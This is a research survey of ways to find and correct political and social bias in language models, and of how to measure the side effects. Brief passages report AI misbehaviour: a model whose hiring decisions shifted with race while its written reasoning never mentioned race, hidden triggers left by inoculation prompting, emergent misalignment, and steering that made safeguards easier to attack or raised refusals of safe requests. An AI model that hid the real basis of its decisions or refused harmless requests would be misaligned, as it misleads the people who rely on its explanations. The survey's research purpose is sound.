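Fine-tuning a model on one political topic can change its answers on others, so a developer who corrects a slant on immigration may also shift the model's answers on the economy. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models*, looked for the neurons that cause this spread in four Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 8 billion parameters.

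They used about 6,000 questions on crime, the economy, gender, immigration, race and science, each with a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer. For each topic, they trained one copy of the model on the left-leaning answers and another on the right-leaning ones. They then ran both copies on the same text and scored each neuron by how differently it behaved in the two:

S = √(average of (aᴿ − aᴸ)²)

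Here aᴿ and aᴸ are the neuron's activations in the right-leaning and left-leaning copies, and the average covers all response tokens. The researchers kept roughly the top 5% of neurons for each topic. They called a neuron "general" if they kept it for all six topics and "topic-specific" if they kept it for only some.

Researchers tested the labels "general" and "topic-specific" by running the original model with one group of neurons' activations replaced by those from a right-leaning copy. Replacing the general neurons' activations moved the model's answers to the right across the topics, while replacing the topic-specific neurons' activations moved them mainly on the matching topic.

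General neurons made up about 4.35% of all neurons and topic-specific ones about 0.65%, so almost nine-tenths of each topic's list was the same for every topic. The shared neurons may represent political stance in general. But some neurons may change a lot in any fine-tuning, and the score doesn't adjust for how much a neuron's activation normally varies. Fine-tuning copies of the model on two styles of recipe, for example, would show whether the same neurons score highest when politics isn't involved.

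The correction, which Zhang and colleagues call InhibitFT, freezes the general neurons. During fine-tuning, it sets their gradients to zero so that their weights can't change, while the rest of the model learns as usual. The researchers trained each model on right-leaning answers about one topic and measured how far its stance moved on the other five:

spread = √(average of (new stance − original stance)²)

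A stance of −1 means GPT-4o-mini judged every answer left-leaning, and 1 means it judged every answer right-leaning. The table gives the spread for Llama 3.1 8B.

| Topic of the fine-tuning | Ordinary fine-tuning | General neurons frozen | Random neurons frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crime | 0.85 | 0.43 | 0.91 |
| Race | 0.52 | 0.28 | 0.72 |
| Economy | 0.68 | 0.44 | 0.72 |
| Immigration | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.69 |
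| Gender | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| Science | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| Average | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.69 |

The paper describes this as a 20% reduction, but the average fell by 0.21 from 0.63, which is a third. In the other three models, it fell by 35% to 40%. The stance on the trained topic still shifted about as much as in ordinary fine-tuning. The method therefore reduces the spread by more than 20%, but around two-thirds of it remains.

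It's less clear that freezing neurons works for the reason the paper gives. Freezing more neurons should block at least as much of the spread, but after training on crime, the spread rose from 0.43 at the 5% threshold to 0.70 at 25%. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to general and topic-specific neurons being separated less precisely. However, the larger frozen set contains all the neurons in the smaller one, so the stance must have spread through other parts of the model. The paper gives only one figure per setting, so some of the rise could also be noise.

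The measurements also provide little evidence about neutrality, because the prompts asked for an answer with a political leaning and the judge could only choose left or right. A balanced answer would still have counted for one side. Spread isn't always harmful either, since the original Llama model scored −0.78 on race and a shift of 0.5 to the right would have brought it closer to the middle. To use InhibitFT for a correction, a developer would have to train on even-handed answers instead of right-leaning ones and measure the other topics with paired requests.

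### Setting a concept to its midpoint

A developer can also build in a fixed rule that stops a model from using a concept, instead of controlling what the model learns. The best test of this is on social bias, in Karvonen and Marks (2025), *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*. They had language models screen real resumes for job interviews, changing only the signs of a candidate's race or gender. They measured bias as the difference in interview rates between the two groups.

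In a simple version of the task, instructions not to discriminate kept racial bias below about 2 percentage points in all four open models tested. The researchers then added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name, location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With the same instructions in place, Mistral Small 24B's bias rose from 2 to 11 points in favour of Black candidates. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed biases of 6 to 9 points. Whenever bias appeared, it favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men. Removing the diversity language from the company description made little difference.

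The models' explanations did not reveal the bias. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 resumes when only the demographic signal changed, but it never mentioned race or gender in its written reasoning.

To correct the open models, Karvonen and Marks collected activations on a separate set of artificial scenarios and averaged them for each group. They subtracted one average from the other, divided each entry by how much it normally varies, and scaled the result to length 1. This gave a direction u for race and another for gender. They also calculated b, the midpoint between the two groups' average projections onto u. The edit, called affine concept editing, is

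h → h − (h·u − b)u

If resumes from the two groups have average projections of 3 and 1, b is 2, and the edit moves every projection to 2. Ordinary ablation would move them all to 0. The researchers applied the edit at every layer and every token. Like steering, the edit runs along with the model, but it has no strength to tune and is the same for every request.

The edit usually reduced bias to less than 1 point, and never left more than 2.5. It also worked when the only clue to race was membership of a college's alumni network, such as Howard or Morehouse, two historically Black institutions, although the researchers had found the direction without using colleges. In settings without bias, average acceptance rates changed by no more than 1.8 points. The cost to general knowledge depended on the model:

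| Model | Points lost on MMLU | Score before the edit | Score after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 3.7 | 73.2% | 69.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.1 | 77.3% | 76.2% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.5 | 75.7% | 75.2% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.1 | 79.9% | 79.8% |

Plain ablation worked on Gemma 2 and Mistral in early trials, but it damaged the Gemma 3 models so badly that they stopped giving valid answers. Karvonen and Marks suggest this happened because activations in Gemma 3 are unusually large.

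This is some of the strongest evidence for correcting a bias internally, because it reverses the usual result that prompting works better than steering. The instructions failed as soon as the task became realistic, while the edit kept working. But hiring is unusually well suited to this kind of edit, because a candidate's race should not influence the decision, so the model loses nothing it needs when the edit hides race. A model that writes political essays has to know which side the user wants it to argue for. If the developer moved every request to the partisan midpoint, the model might write the same noncommittal essay for everyone.

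The method would transfer better to tasks in which politics should be irrelevant, such as deciding whether a post breaks a website's rules, whichever party its author supports. Even then, the midpoint has to come from the right kind of text. In Tam's experiments, the midpoint between the two parties' tweets was about zero, while the assistant's neutral answers averaged 0.169. An edit based on the tweets would have moved those neutral answers by about as much as the whole gap between the parties.

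### Removing features by hand

Karvonen and Marks knew in advance which concepts to remove. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) proposes SHIFT, a method for cases in which a person has to find the unwanted concepts by reading a model's features. To improve a classifier, the researchers traced which SAE features contributed to its decisions, had a person judge which of those were irrelevant to the task, and ablated the irrelevant ones.

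*Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) explains SHIFT using the example of a classifier that reads a text and decides whether someone is a doctor or a nurse. If the classifier relies on the person's gender, a reviewer will find features that respond to feminine pronouns and can remove them. The classifier then has to use what the text says about the person's work.

This test doesn't show that SHIFT would work on viewpoint bias, because the test is too easy. Particular words mark gender, so gender features are simple to recognise, and pronouns have no bearing on whether someone is a nurse. The classifier's answers can also be scored as right or wrong. When a model writes a weak essay against gun control, the features involved might represent caution, counterarguments or the user's politics. Each is useful in some answers, so a reviewer can't tell from a feature's description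 alone that it is irrelevant. Kabir's experiment suggests that removing too much may even create a new bias, since Gemma refused more often with 71 political features removed.

SHIFT is more promising for narrow political decisions. For example, a model that ranks news articles for quality might use a feature that represents a newspaper's partisan reputation. A reviewer could reasonably remove that feature and check that the rankings still reflect the articles' accuracy.

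### Screening the training data

A developer who plans to retrain a model can first use its internals to inspect the training examples. One way is to use persona vectors, which Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025 for traits such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). To compute a persona vector, the developer has the model answer the same questions under two system prompts, one meant to elicit the trait and one meant to elicit its opposite, and subtracts the average activations under the second prompt from those under the first. Training examples whose activations point strongly along the vector are likely to teach the model the trait.

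*Concept Influence* (2026) compared this kind of screening with influence functions, an older technique that uses gradients to estimate how each training example affected the model. The researchers took data that encourages bad behaviour, removed the examples that each method flagged, and fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on the rest. For sycophancy, screening with activation directions worked better than influence functions on both models.

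Screening depends on the trait being concentrated in a limited number of examples. Xiao and Aranguri developed a method for screening training pairs of preferred and rejected answers. It subtracts the average activation on the rejected answer from the average on the preferred one, and flags pairs whose difference points towards the unwanted behaviour. In their own test, removing the 30,000 most suspicious pairs eliminated 63% of the behaviour. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) applied the same method to sycophancy, found no reduction after removing 60,000 pairs, and concluded that the training signal for sycophancy was spread thinly over the data.

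Viewpoint bias could easily be spread thinly too, and the developer would then have to change what training rewards instead of deleting examples.

Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, describe how to do this with features. They compare SAE features on the preferred and rejected answers in a dataset, and use statistical tests to find the concepts that separate the two groups. A person then decides which concepts the model should be allowed to learn. One way to block a concept is to subtract its score s from the reward r:

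r′ = r − λs

Suppose a reward model gives a progressive essay 2.0 and an equally good conservative essay 1.5. If a feature for progressive advocacy scores 1 on the first essay and 0 on the second, setting λ to 0.5 makes the rewards equal. This correction would also lower the reward for a progressive essay that the user had asked for, which could teach the model to write those essays badly. The developer would have to set λ so that matching requests from both sides get equal rewards on average, and check this for each topic. A single λ wouldn't fit a reward model that leans left on climate change and slightly right on taxation, like those that Fulay and colleagues studied.

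Bhalla and colleagues planted traits such as cheerfulness, formality and overconfidence in 5% of the training prompts for Llama 3.1 8B and tested four methods of reducing them. Reward shaping (subtracting the concept's score), steering during training and prompting during training all reduced the traits substantially. Filtering out the tokens that carried a trait was less reliable for broad traits. A political slant is also a broad trait, and nobody planted it, so it would probably be harder to remove than the traits in this test.

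### Steering and ablation during training

The developer can also use the persona vector during training to steer the model towards the unwanted trait, a method called preventative steering. Training changes the weights only as much as is needed to reproduce the examples. If the added vector already accounts for the bad trait in the examples, training shifts the weights less towards it. The developer removes the vector after training, and the model should then no longer show the trait.

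Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, tested this on fine-tuning in which bad advice on one subject makes a model misbehave on others, the kind that activates OpenAI's misaligned-persona feature. Training Qwen2.5 7B on bad legal advice made 25.3% of its answers to general questions misaligned. Adding an "evil" vector during training reduced this to 1.0%. The average reduction across four subjects was 96.6%.

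The vector also interfered with other learning. The model learned much less of the bad legal advice itself, which is welcome here but would be a problem if the developer wanted it to learn the subject. The results were much worse in reinforcement learning. Ordinary training raised a smaller Qwen model's score on maths problems from 66% to 91%. With the vector at a strength of 1, the score stayed at 66%, and at 5 it fell to 38%. This is a serious limitation because many developers now rely on reinforcement learning in post-training.

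A simpler method did nearly as well without these drawbacks. Kaczér and colleagues mixed 5% ordinary, well-behaved examples into the training data. They chose the examples that deliberately misaligned models predicted worst relative to a normal model. This reduced misalignment by 94.3%, and the model still learned the subject. Adding 5% ordinary examples did no harm in the maths test.

*Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (Tang, Murillo and colleagues, 2026) found preventative steering less effective. Training three models on examples full of sycophancy or hallucination raised their scores for the trait to between 89% and 100%. At the strongest steering, the scores were still 28% to 76% for sycophancy and 70% to 95% for hallucination. The hallucination vector changed how often the models refused harmful requests far more than it changed hallucination.

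Concept-ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, does the opposite of preventative steering. The developer picks out the directions that represent an unwanted concept and removes them from the activations throughout training:

h → h − Σ(h·dᵢ)dᵢ

The directions dᵢ have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. The model can't use the concept to fit the training examples, so it has to learn them another way. After training, the developer stops the ablation and the model runs normally.

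*Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compared preventative steering with concept-ablation fine-tuning in nine experiments. In each, the training data taught a wanted trait, such as answering in French, together with an unwanted one, such as giving harmful advice. On average, preventative steering offered a better trade-off between keeping the wanted trait and suppressing the unwanted one. The results varied a lot between experiments, and the uncertainty in the averages was large.

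They also tested inoculation prompting, which replaces the vector with an instruction. The developer trains the model with a system prompt that asks for the bad behaviour, then removes the prompt. According to Riché and colleagues, earlier work found that this reduced misalignment by 75% to 90% in production reinforcement learning, so it has been useful outside small experiments. But it left hidden triggers, and models trained with a prompt to be malicious could misbehave when a later prompt told them *not* to be. Similarly, if a developer trained a model with an instruction to favour progressives, a business that later told it not to favour progressives might bring the slant back.

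### What a political version would need

Persona vectors and concept-ablation fine-tuning were not designed for political viewpoint bias. Sycophancy and malice are visible in a single answer, but viewpoint bias often shows only when the model's answers to both sides are compared.

A persona vector made from a system prompt that asks for evasive answers to conservatives might represent evasiveness in general. If a developer added it to every training example, it would also supply evasiveness on progressive requests, where the data contains none. Training would then push the model to compensate by becoming bolder on those requests, which could make the unequal treatment worse. To avoid this, the developer would have to add the vector only on conservative requests, which requires a reliable detector, or use data in which both sides get the same evasive treatment.

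If concept ablation removes directions that carry knowledge of conservative arguments, the model can't use that knowledge to make those arguments during training. The developer would need to find directions that represent the unequal treatment itself and test them on matching requests from both sides.

Riché and colleagues' method may fit viewpoint bias better. They train a small add-on to the weights, called an inoculation adapter, only on examples of the unwanted trait. They keep it attached but frozen during the main training, then discard it. An adapter can respond differently to different requests, so unlike a single vector, it could learn a rule such as "answer progressives fully and conservatives evasively". In an experiment with a base model, the adapters were the only methods that suppressed sycophancy, and they did so only partly. Nobody appears to have tried them on political slant.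 The version that suppressed unwanted traits most strongly also kept less of what the developer wanted.

### What developers say they use

When developers describe how they correct political slant, they mostly cite system prompts and ordinary training. A system prompt takes the least work, and Anthropic publishes the one it uses on its own site, which asks Claude for balance. Phan and colleagues tested this prompt on Claude Opus 4.7 with 50 pairs of opposing subjects, such as labour unions and the Chamber of Commerce. They asked the model to argue that each subject is good, bad, right or wrong.

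The prompt raised the judge score for consistent framing of the two sides from 39.3% to 50.8% and lowered the score for helpfulness from 64.3% to 52.4%, so their average hardly changed. On these requests, the prompt seems to have made Claude treat the sides more alike partly by making it more reluctant to argue for either.

Character training is more permanent. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes it as shaping a model's personality through data that shows how the model should and should not behave. Anthropic's published account of political bias in Claude gives examples of the traits Anthropic rewards. Claude should be impossible to identify as conservative or liberal, avoid rhetoric that could unduly change people's political views, and generally keep personal opinions on issues like abortion to itself. Traits like these describe single answers, so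 a model could satisfy all of them and still put more effort into one side's essays. The developer has to check for that separately with paired requests.

Phan and colleagues developed a method called Political Consistency Training that directly targets unequal treatment. They used reinforcement learning on Alibaba's Qwen3-14B with only about 1,000 prompts. For half the prompts, a judge model compared each answer with a left-leaning and a right-leaning example on the same topic, and gave the highest reward to answers midway between the two. The method multiplied this reward by a helpfulness score, so the model couldn't do well by refusing or giving noncommittal answers. For the other half, it rewarded only helpfulness.

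| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent framing of the two sides | 20.9% | 61.5% |
| Helpfulness | 51.6% | 95.1% |
| Even-handedness on Anthropic's public pairs | 82% | 98% |
| Refusals on Anthropic's public pairs | 4% | 0% |

The even-handedness result is the most convincing, because Anthropic's prompts differ from those used in training. The helpfulness score, which Phan and colleagues call "Helpfulness Consistency", is an average over all answers, so much of its rise could come from the model becoming more willing to help anyone. The framing reward depends on the example answers. If the left-leaning examples are milder than the right-leaning ones, the midpoint is off-centre and the model will learn that slant. When the model had to choose between US policy proposals, it still preferred left-leaning ones, though less strongly than before.

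This training did not use the model's internals, and it sets a high standard for methods that do. Zhang and colleagues' study is the only one here that used internal analysis to alter political training, and it measured stance instead of even-handedness. A fair comparison would require training the same model on the same requests with and without an internal method, then measuring which version treats the two sides more equally and changes less on other topics.

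No developer appears to have publicly reported using a released model's features to correct its political lean. The closest case is Anthropic's work on Claude Opus 4.6, in which researchers used descriptions of the model's activations to find the faulty training data that caused it to give answers in the wrong language. Developers publish only part of what they do in post-training, so some may have tried to correct political slant this way without reporting it.

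## Measuring the side effects of a correction

A correction can close the gap in how a model treats two sides and still make the model worse, for example by making it refuse harmless requests or get facts wrong. To check for this, the developer runs the original and corrected models on the same tests, with the same settings, and compares the answers. It is also useful to test the original model with an instruction to be balanced in its system prompt. If the correction does more damage than that instruction without reducing the bias further, it isn't worth releasing.

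### A test plan

| What to test | What to measure | Failure it catches |
|---|---|---|
| Target bias on unseen topics and phrasings | Even-handedness on paired requests that played no part in building or tuning the correction | The correction works only on familiar prompts |
| Over-correction | How often each side gets the worse answer, topic by topic | The model now favours the other side |
| General capability | Accuracy on knowledge, reasoning, maths and coding tests | The correction damages the model in general |
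| Politically charged facts | Accuracy on questions with settled answers, half of them unwelcome to each side | The model treats facts as matters of opinion or bends them towards one side |
| Refusals | Refusal rates on harmless requests, political and non-political, for each side | The gap closes because the model refuses both sides |
| Fluency | Ratings of long answers in every supported language | The text becomes repetitive, broken or irrelevant |
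| Social bias | Stereotyping in multiple-choice and open answers | Less political slant comes with more stereotyping |
| Safety behaviour | Compliance with harmful requests, on several benchmarks | The correction weakens safeguards |
| One-sided text on request | The strength of persuasive essays for each side, scored separately | The model can no longer argue a case |

Before building the correction, the developer should set aside whole topics and whole ways of phrasing a request for testing. Amayuelas and colleagues built their prompts from five sentence frames, five aspects of each topic and five words for each stance, which gives 125 prompts for each side of a topic. A developer could build the correction from four of the frames and test it on the fifth. Wording affected their results so much that success with familiar phrasings is weak evidence of success with others.

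Over-correction is easy to miss if the score ignores direction. *Bias Beyond Borders* calculates the reduction in bias as

|bias before| − |bias after|

If bias is measured by the absolute value of a score, a model that moves from −2 (left-leaning) to +1 (right-leaning) shows a reduction of 1, although it now leans right. Averaging over topics can hide the same problem when a model leans left on some topics and right on others.

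The test of politically charged facts could include the human contribution to global warming and the small share of US gun murders known to involve rifles. A correction that makes the model more neutral could easily make it say that opinions differ on both. The developer should ask about each fact in liberal and conservative wording and check that the answer stays the same.

A model's ability to argue one side on request needs its own test, because a correction can make the model more even-handed by weakening its essays for the side it favored. Suppose a judge gives the original model's essays 8 out of 10 for one side and 6 for the other, and gives the corrected model's essays 6 for both. The correction has closed the gap without improving the essays for the disadvantaged side. It would also take the model further from Anthropic's goal that Claude make the best case for most viewpoints when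 asked.

### Refusal steering in Phi-3 Mini

Changing a single feature can do a lot of damage. In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) tried to make Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, refuse more unsafe requests. They asked it how to make a Molotov cocktail and found fewer than 100 SAE features that were active on at least two tokens of its refusal. They then amplified candidate features and chose the one that most strongly and consistently made the model refuse other unsafe requests. In the main tests they clamped this feature, fixing its strength at 10 or 12 regardless of the text.

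| Measure | No steering | Safety system prompt | Feature at 10 | Feature at 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe prompts refused (WildGuard) | 58.3% | 69.5% | 90.7% | 96.0% |
| Safe prompts refused (WildGuard) | 6.0% | 18.1% | 40.6% | 68.4% |
| Safe prompts refused (XSTest) | 21.6% | 55.2% | 36.4% | 45.6% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 68.8% | 68.0% | 58.6% | 36.0% |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 65.0% | 67.2% | 60.1% | 53.8% |
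| School maths (GSM8K) | 82.5% | 83.5% | 70.0% | 35.6% |

Some extra refusals of safe prompts were to be expected. The lower scores on the last three tests are more surprising, because O'Brien and colleagues found no case in which the steered model refused a test question. It gave more wrong answers, including on subjects such as mathematics that have nothing to do with safety. The system prompt barely lowered scores on these tests, although it caused more refusals of safe XSTest prompts than steering did.

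To see whether refusal was the problem, the researchers amplified a feature for Western philosophy instead. Accuracy sometimes fell even further, and the model claimed that Alan Turing had created the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. The damage therefore seems to come from clamping a feature this strongly, whatever the feature represents. They also steered refusal in Llama 3.1 8B, where MMLU accuracy fell from 68.0% to 59.1%. (The paper also reports a rise in refusals of safe XSTest prompts from 8% to 60.65%, but it gives exactly the same 60.65% for maths accuracy, so one of the two figures may be a copying error.)

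These are small models, and the Phi-3 dictionary had only 24,576 features, so steering with more specific features from a larger dictionary might do less harm. Anthropic found a usable range of steering strengths for Claude 3 Sonnet, despite some off-target effects. The Phi-3 feature changed the model's text mostly at strengths above 10, and accuracy had already begun to fall by that point. A developer has to check whether a usable range exists for each feature and model.

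### Benchmarks of steering's side effects

General capability tests can also miss serious side effects. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringSafety*, steered small Gemma, Llama and Qwen models to refuse less, hallucinate less or show less social bias. They used five steering methods and 18 datasets, which cover nine areas from refusal and reasoning to morality and political views. Their measure of side effects, which they call entanglement, is

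√(average of (score after − score before)²)

Entanglement is the average absolute change in score across all datasets outside the area the correction targets. If one of two scores rises by 10 points and the other falls by 10, entanglement is 10, whereas a plain average of the changes would be zero. Because entanglement counts improvements as well as losses, the developer also has to look at the separate scores.

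Reasoning scores hardly changed, with average entanglement below 2%, but answers on politics changed a lot. Siu and colleagues asked the models to agree with either a left-leaning or a right-leaning statement, using the pairs from Fulay and colleagues. Depending on the model, steering against hallucination shifted the answers by as much as 25 percentage points to the right or 28 to the left. A correction with no political purpose can therefore create a political slant, at least in forced choices. The developer should repeat the bias audit after any change to the model's activations.

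Siu and colleagues normally discarded any steering that changed the model's predictions on ordinary instructions too much. Without this filter, entanglement often more than doubled. Steering only when a condition was met usually reduced entanglement again, but it worked poorly for social bias, because the bias prompts looked so much like ordinary ones that the condition was met too often. Political requests could cause the same problem.

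Steering during training can also have side effects that a general benchmark misses. When Tang and colleagues increased the strength of each vector, MMLU accuracy varied by no more than 2.1 points. Yet the vector meant to prevent hallucination cut the success rate of harmful requests on HarmBench, a safety benchmark, from 72.3% to 4.4% in the smaller Qwen model. This unintended effect made the model safer, but others might be harmful.

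Safety benchmarks can also give conflicting results. When Tang and colleagues used the sycophancy vector on the larger Qwen model, its HarmBench result stayed at 48%. Its StrongREJECT score for harmful answers improved, falling from 67% to 61%, but its compliance with unsafe XSTest prompts rose from 42% to 59%. Each result comes from a single run, so small differences may be noise. Still, a developer who used only one of these benchmarks could have concluded that the vector made the model safer, made it less safe, or had no effect on safety, depending on the benchmark.

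A feature's label is a poor guide to which safeguards will change. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) found no consistent link between a trait's meaning and its effect on safety. For example, steering towards openness generally made attacks on a model's safeguards more successful, while steering towards cooperation with other AIs made them less successful.

In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) tried to predict the side effects of steering. They steered around 50 behaviours in each of three open models and had a judge score every answer for 67 behaviours on a scale from 1 to 4. Between 33% and 50% of the pairs of steered and scored behaviours they tested showed a significant side effect, typically of 0.20 to 0.25 points. Steering in random directions changed scores by only about 0.007 points, so general disruption doesn't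 explain the results.

Developers sometimes check in advance whether a steering direction resembles the direction for refusal, assuming that dissimilar directions won't interfere. Ong and colleagues found that this check doesn't work, because similarity between directions explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects. Similarity is also symmetric, so it can't explain side effects that aren't. In one Gemma model, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Their own method, which estimates how a change will spread through later layers, correctly predicted whether a behaviour would increase or decrease in 68% to 78% of the cases it flagged, so it can help developers decide what to test first but can't replace the tests.

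About 64% of the variation in their results was in how brief or elaborate the answers were. Graders of even-handedness look for depth and engagement, so a correction might raise the score partly by making every answer longer. The developer should therefore also compare answers of similar length.

*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents SteerScope, the broadest comparison so far, which applies 15 measures to 23 methods on two Gemma 2 models. No form of activation steering was more effective than a well-written prompt without also causing more side effects. The task was to insert a concept into answers, as in AxBench, so the methods may rank differently when the task is to remove a slant.

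SteerScope also shows why every supported language needs testing. It tested steering built in English on requests in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. Steering the smaller model with the difference between average activations inserted the concept about as well as in English, but the loss of fluency rose from 0.26 to 0.58 on a two-point scale. With prompting, the loss stayed below 0.02.

Newer methods are designed to prevent side effects instead of only measuring them. *STR* (2026), for example, trains a replacement for part of the model to keep specified behaviours stable under steering. The developer still has to know which behaviours to specify, and needs separate tests for the rest.

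### How a good score can mislead

Multiple-choice tests are easy to run, but a format habit can be mistaken for a change of view. At high steering strengths, the Phi-3 model chose option C on MMLU far more often than any other letter. The same habit could skew the results of a political quiz unless the developer shuffles the options. Even then, the chosen letters don't measure emphasis, tone or omissions, which is why OpenAI avoids multiple choice in its political test.

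Short questions can also understate a bias that appears when a model is pressed to take a side. In *PoliticsBench*, Khetan and Khetan (2026) put eight models through role-played scenarios in which this pressure builds over four stages. On a scale from 0 to 5, the models' commitment to a stance averaged 4.47 in the scenarios and 3.08 when they were asked directly for their views. Developers should therefore test a correction in conversations like these as well as on single questions.

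The grader may have its own political lean. Khetan and Khetan gave three judge models one left-leaning, one right-leaning and one balanced answer to score from −100 (conservative) to +100 (liberal). The average scores were 50.1, −62.3 and 15.5. A developer who corrected a model until these judges gave it zero would therefore push it to the right of the balanced answer. The judges came from different companies and were chosen to span the political range, but they all scored the balanced answer similarly, so averaging their scores didn't remove the lean. However, the test used only one balanced answer, which may itself have leaned slightly left.

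To look for such a lean, a developer can grade several answers that people on both sides have accepted as balanced and use their average score as the neutral point. *Poli-Bias* adds other checks. Its main judge came from a company whose models were not in the test, a judge from another company rescored every pair, and the researchers hid country names to see whether the scores changed. For US politics, the developer could hide the names of parties and politicians.

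Human ratings are the most direct check, although people disagree too. In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), the average score from three judge models correlated at 0.626 with the average from three human raters on 100 political answers. The researchers chose the kind of answer on which the judges disagreed most. This level of agreement may be enough to compare averages over many answers, but a single score is unreliable.

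Tuning and testing on the same prompts also inflates results. *Steering Towards Fairness* (2025) and *Bias Beyond Borders* both build their steering vectors from statements in the Political Compass quiz, and *Bias Beyond Borders* also uses the quiz to measure the result. An improvement on the quiz could mean only that the vectors capture how to answer it.

Choosing the steering strength on the test set has a similar effect. Suppose a developer tries 20 equally good strengths, and each score has an independent random error with a standard error of 0.6 points. The best score will be about 1.1 points too high on average. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they chose strengths on their full English test set, which may make those results slightly optimistic. The developer should choose the strength on one set of prompts and report the score on another.

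A grader may count bland answers as balanced. GPT-5 did this with some of Llama 4's answers in Anthropic's comparison of graders, and the judge in Amayuelas and colleagues' study counted two refusals as equal treatment. A correction that made both answers uselessly vague could score close to 100%. To catch this, the developer has to score each answer's helpfulness separately and count caveats and refusals for each side. Amayuelas and colleagues found that models hedged more when arguing against something than when arguing for it, by 0.43 points on a five-point scale. Models also refused to argue against something 2.86 times as often, though most of the refusals came from three of the 11 models.

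### Sampling error

Small improvements in even-handedness are often too small to distinguish from chance. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error for a test in which each item passes or fails. If p is the share that passes and n is the number of items, it is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

For a score of 95% on 1,350 pairs, this is √(0.95 × 0.05/1,350) = 0.0059, or about 0.6 percentage points. For 96%, it is about 0.53 points. If the two scores come from independent runs, the standard error of the difference is

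√(0.59² + 0.53²) ≈ 0.80 points

A difference of one point is therefore only about 1.25 standard errors, well short of the 1.96 that researchers usually require.

This calculation treats all 1,350 pairs as independent, but they cover only 150 topics, or nine pairs per topic on average. A model that fails one pair on abortion is probably more likely to fail another. If the results for any two pairs on the same topic have a correlation of ρ, Miller's correction for related questions multiplies the standard error by

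√(1 + 8ρ)

Even a correlation of 0.1 raises the standard error of the difference from 0.80 to 1.07 points, so a one-point improvement is only 0.93 standard errors. The true correlation could be higher or lower. On one reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that accounting for such correlation tripled the standard error.

The developer can recover much of the lost precision by comparing the two models pair by pair. Suppose the original model fails 68 of the 1,350 pairs and the corrected one fails 54. If 40 pairs fail with both models, 28 fail only with the original and 14 only with the corrected one. The improvement is 14 pairs, or 1.04 points, and its standard error is

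√((28 + 14)/1,350 − (14/1,350)²)/√1,350 ≈ 0.48 points

The improvement is now 2.2 standard errors, compared with 1.3 if the developer had treated the runs as independent. The same allowance for related topics reduces the 2.2 to 1.6. Adding new topics would help more than adding prompts on the old ones.

Sampling several answers to each prompt also helps. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) finds that paired comparisons with averaged answers can detect differences several times smaller. Miller advises against setting the model's temperature (the randomness of its word choice) to zero instead, because this changes the behaviour under test and can increase the variation between questions.

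Published error bars may be too narrow. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Messing, which found that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40% to 60% too small. Anthropic also warns that its even-handedness scores may vary more between runs than the reported intervals indicate.

### Release criteria and monitoring

The developer should decide what counts as a pass before seeing any results, because with nine kinds of test it's easy to excuse a bad result afterwards. *A Calibrated Instrument* describes a suitable design for comparing two versions of a model. It includes a null test, which compares two samples from the same model. If this test finds a difference, the procedure is faulty or its error bars are too narrow. The method that the paper adapts also used positive controls, which are cases with a known effect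 that the test should detect. For a bias correction, a positive control could be a version of the model that the developer has deliberately steered too far.

For side effects, "no significant difference" is a bad criterion, because a small test will rarely find one. It's better to set the largest acceptable loss and require the data to rule out anything worse. Suppose the developer will accept a rise of up to 2 points in refusals of harmless requests. In a test of 500 requests, the original model refuses 20 and the corrected one refuses 25, with 15 refused by both. The rise is 1 point with a standard error of 0.77, which isn't significant. But the upper limit, at the usual 5% error rate, is

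1 + 1.645 × 0.77 ≈ 2.3 points

The correction fails because the test can't rule out a rise of more than 2 points. If the rates were the same on 2,000 requests, the upper limit would be about 1.6 points and the correction would pass.

A reasonable set of criteria might be:

- The number of uneven pairs on unseen topics falls by at least half, and neither side gets the worse answer in the remaining pairs more often than chance would explain.
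- Refusals of harmless requests rise by less than 2 points for each side.
- Accuracy on general knowledge and charged facts falls by less than 1 point.
- Neither side's persuasive essays become weaker by more than a margin set in advance.
- No safety or social bias benchmark gets worse by more than its own margin, even if others improve.

The right thresholds depend on the product. When Karvonen and Marks removed race and gender from hiring decisions, the largest loss they measured on MMLU was 3.7 points. That loss might be acceptable in a tool that only screens resumes but not in a general assistant. The developer also needs a rule for isolated failures. If a harmless correction goes through 20 independent tests, each with a 5% false alarm rate, it has a 64% chance of failing at least one. Repeating a failed test once on new prompts is fair, as long as the developer set that rule before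 testing began.

Once a correction passes, the developer can run the corrected model on recent requests without showing anyone its answers. The developer can then release it to a small, randomly chosen share of users while the rest keep the original model. Random assignment makes the two groups' refusals, complaints and ratings directly comparable. The developer has to keep the original available throughout and set limits in advance for switching back to it.

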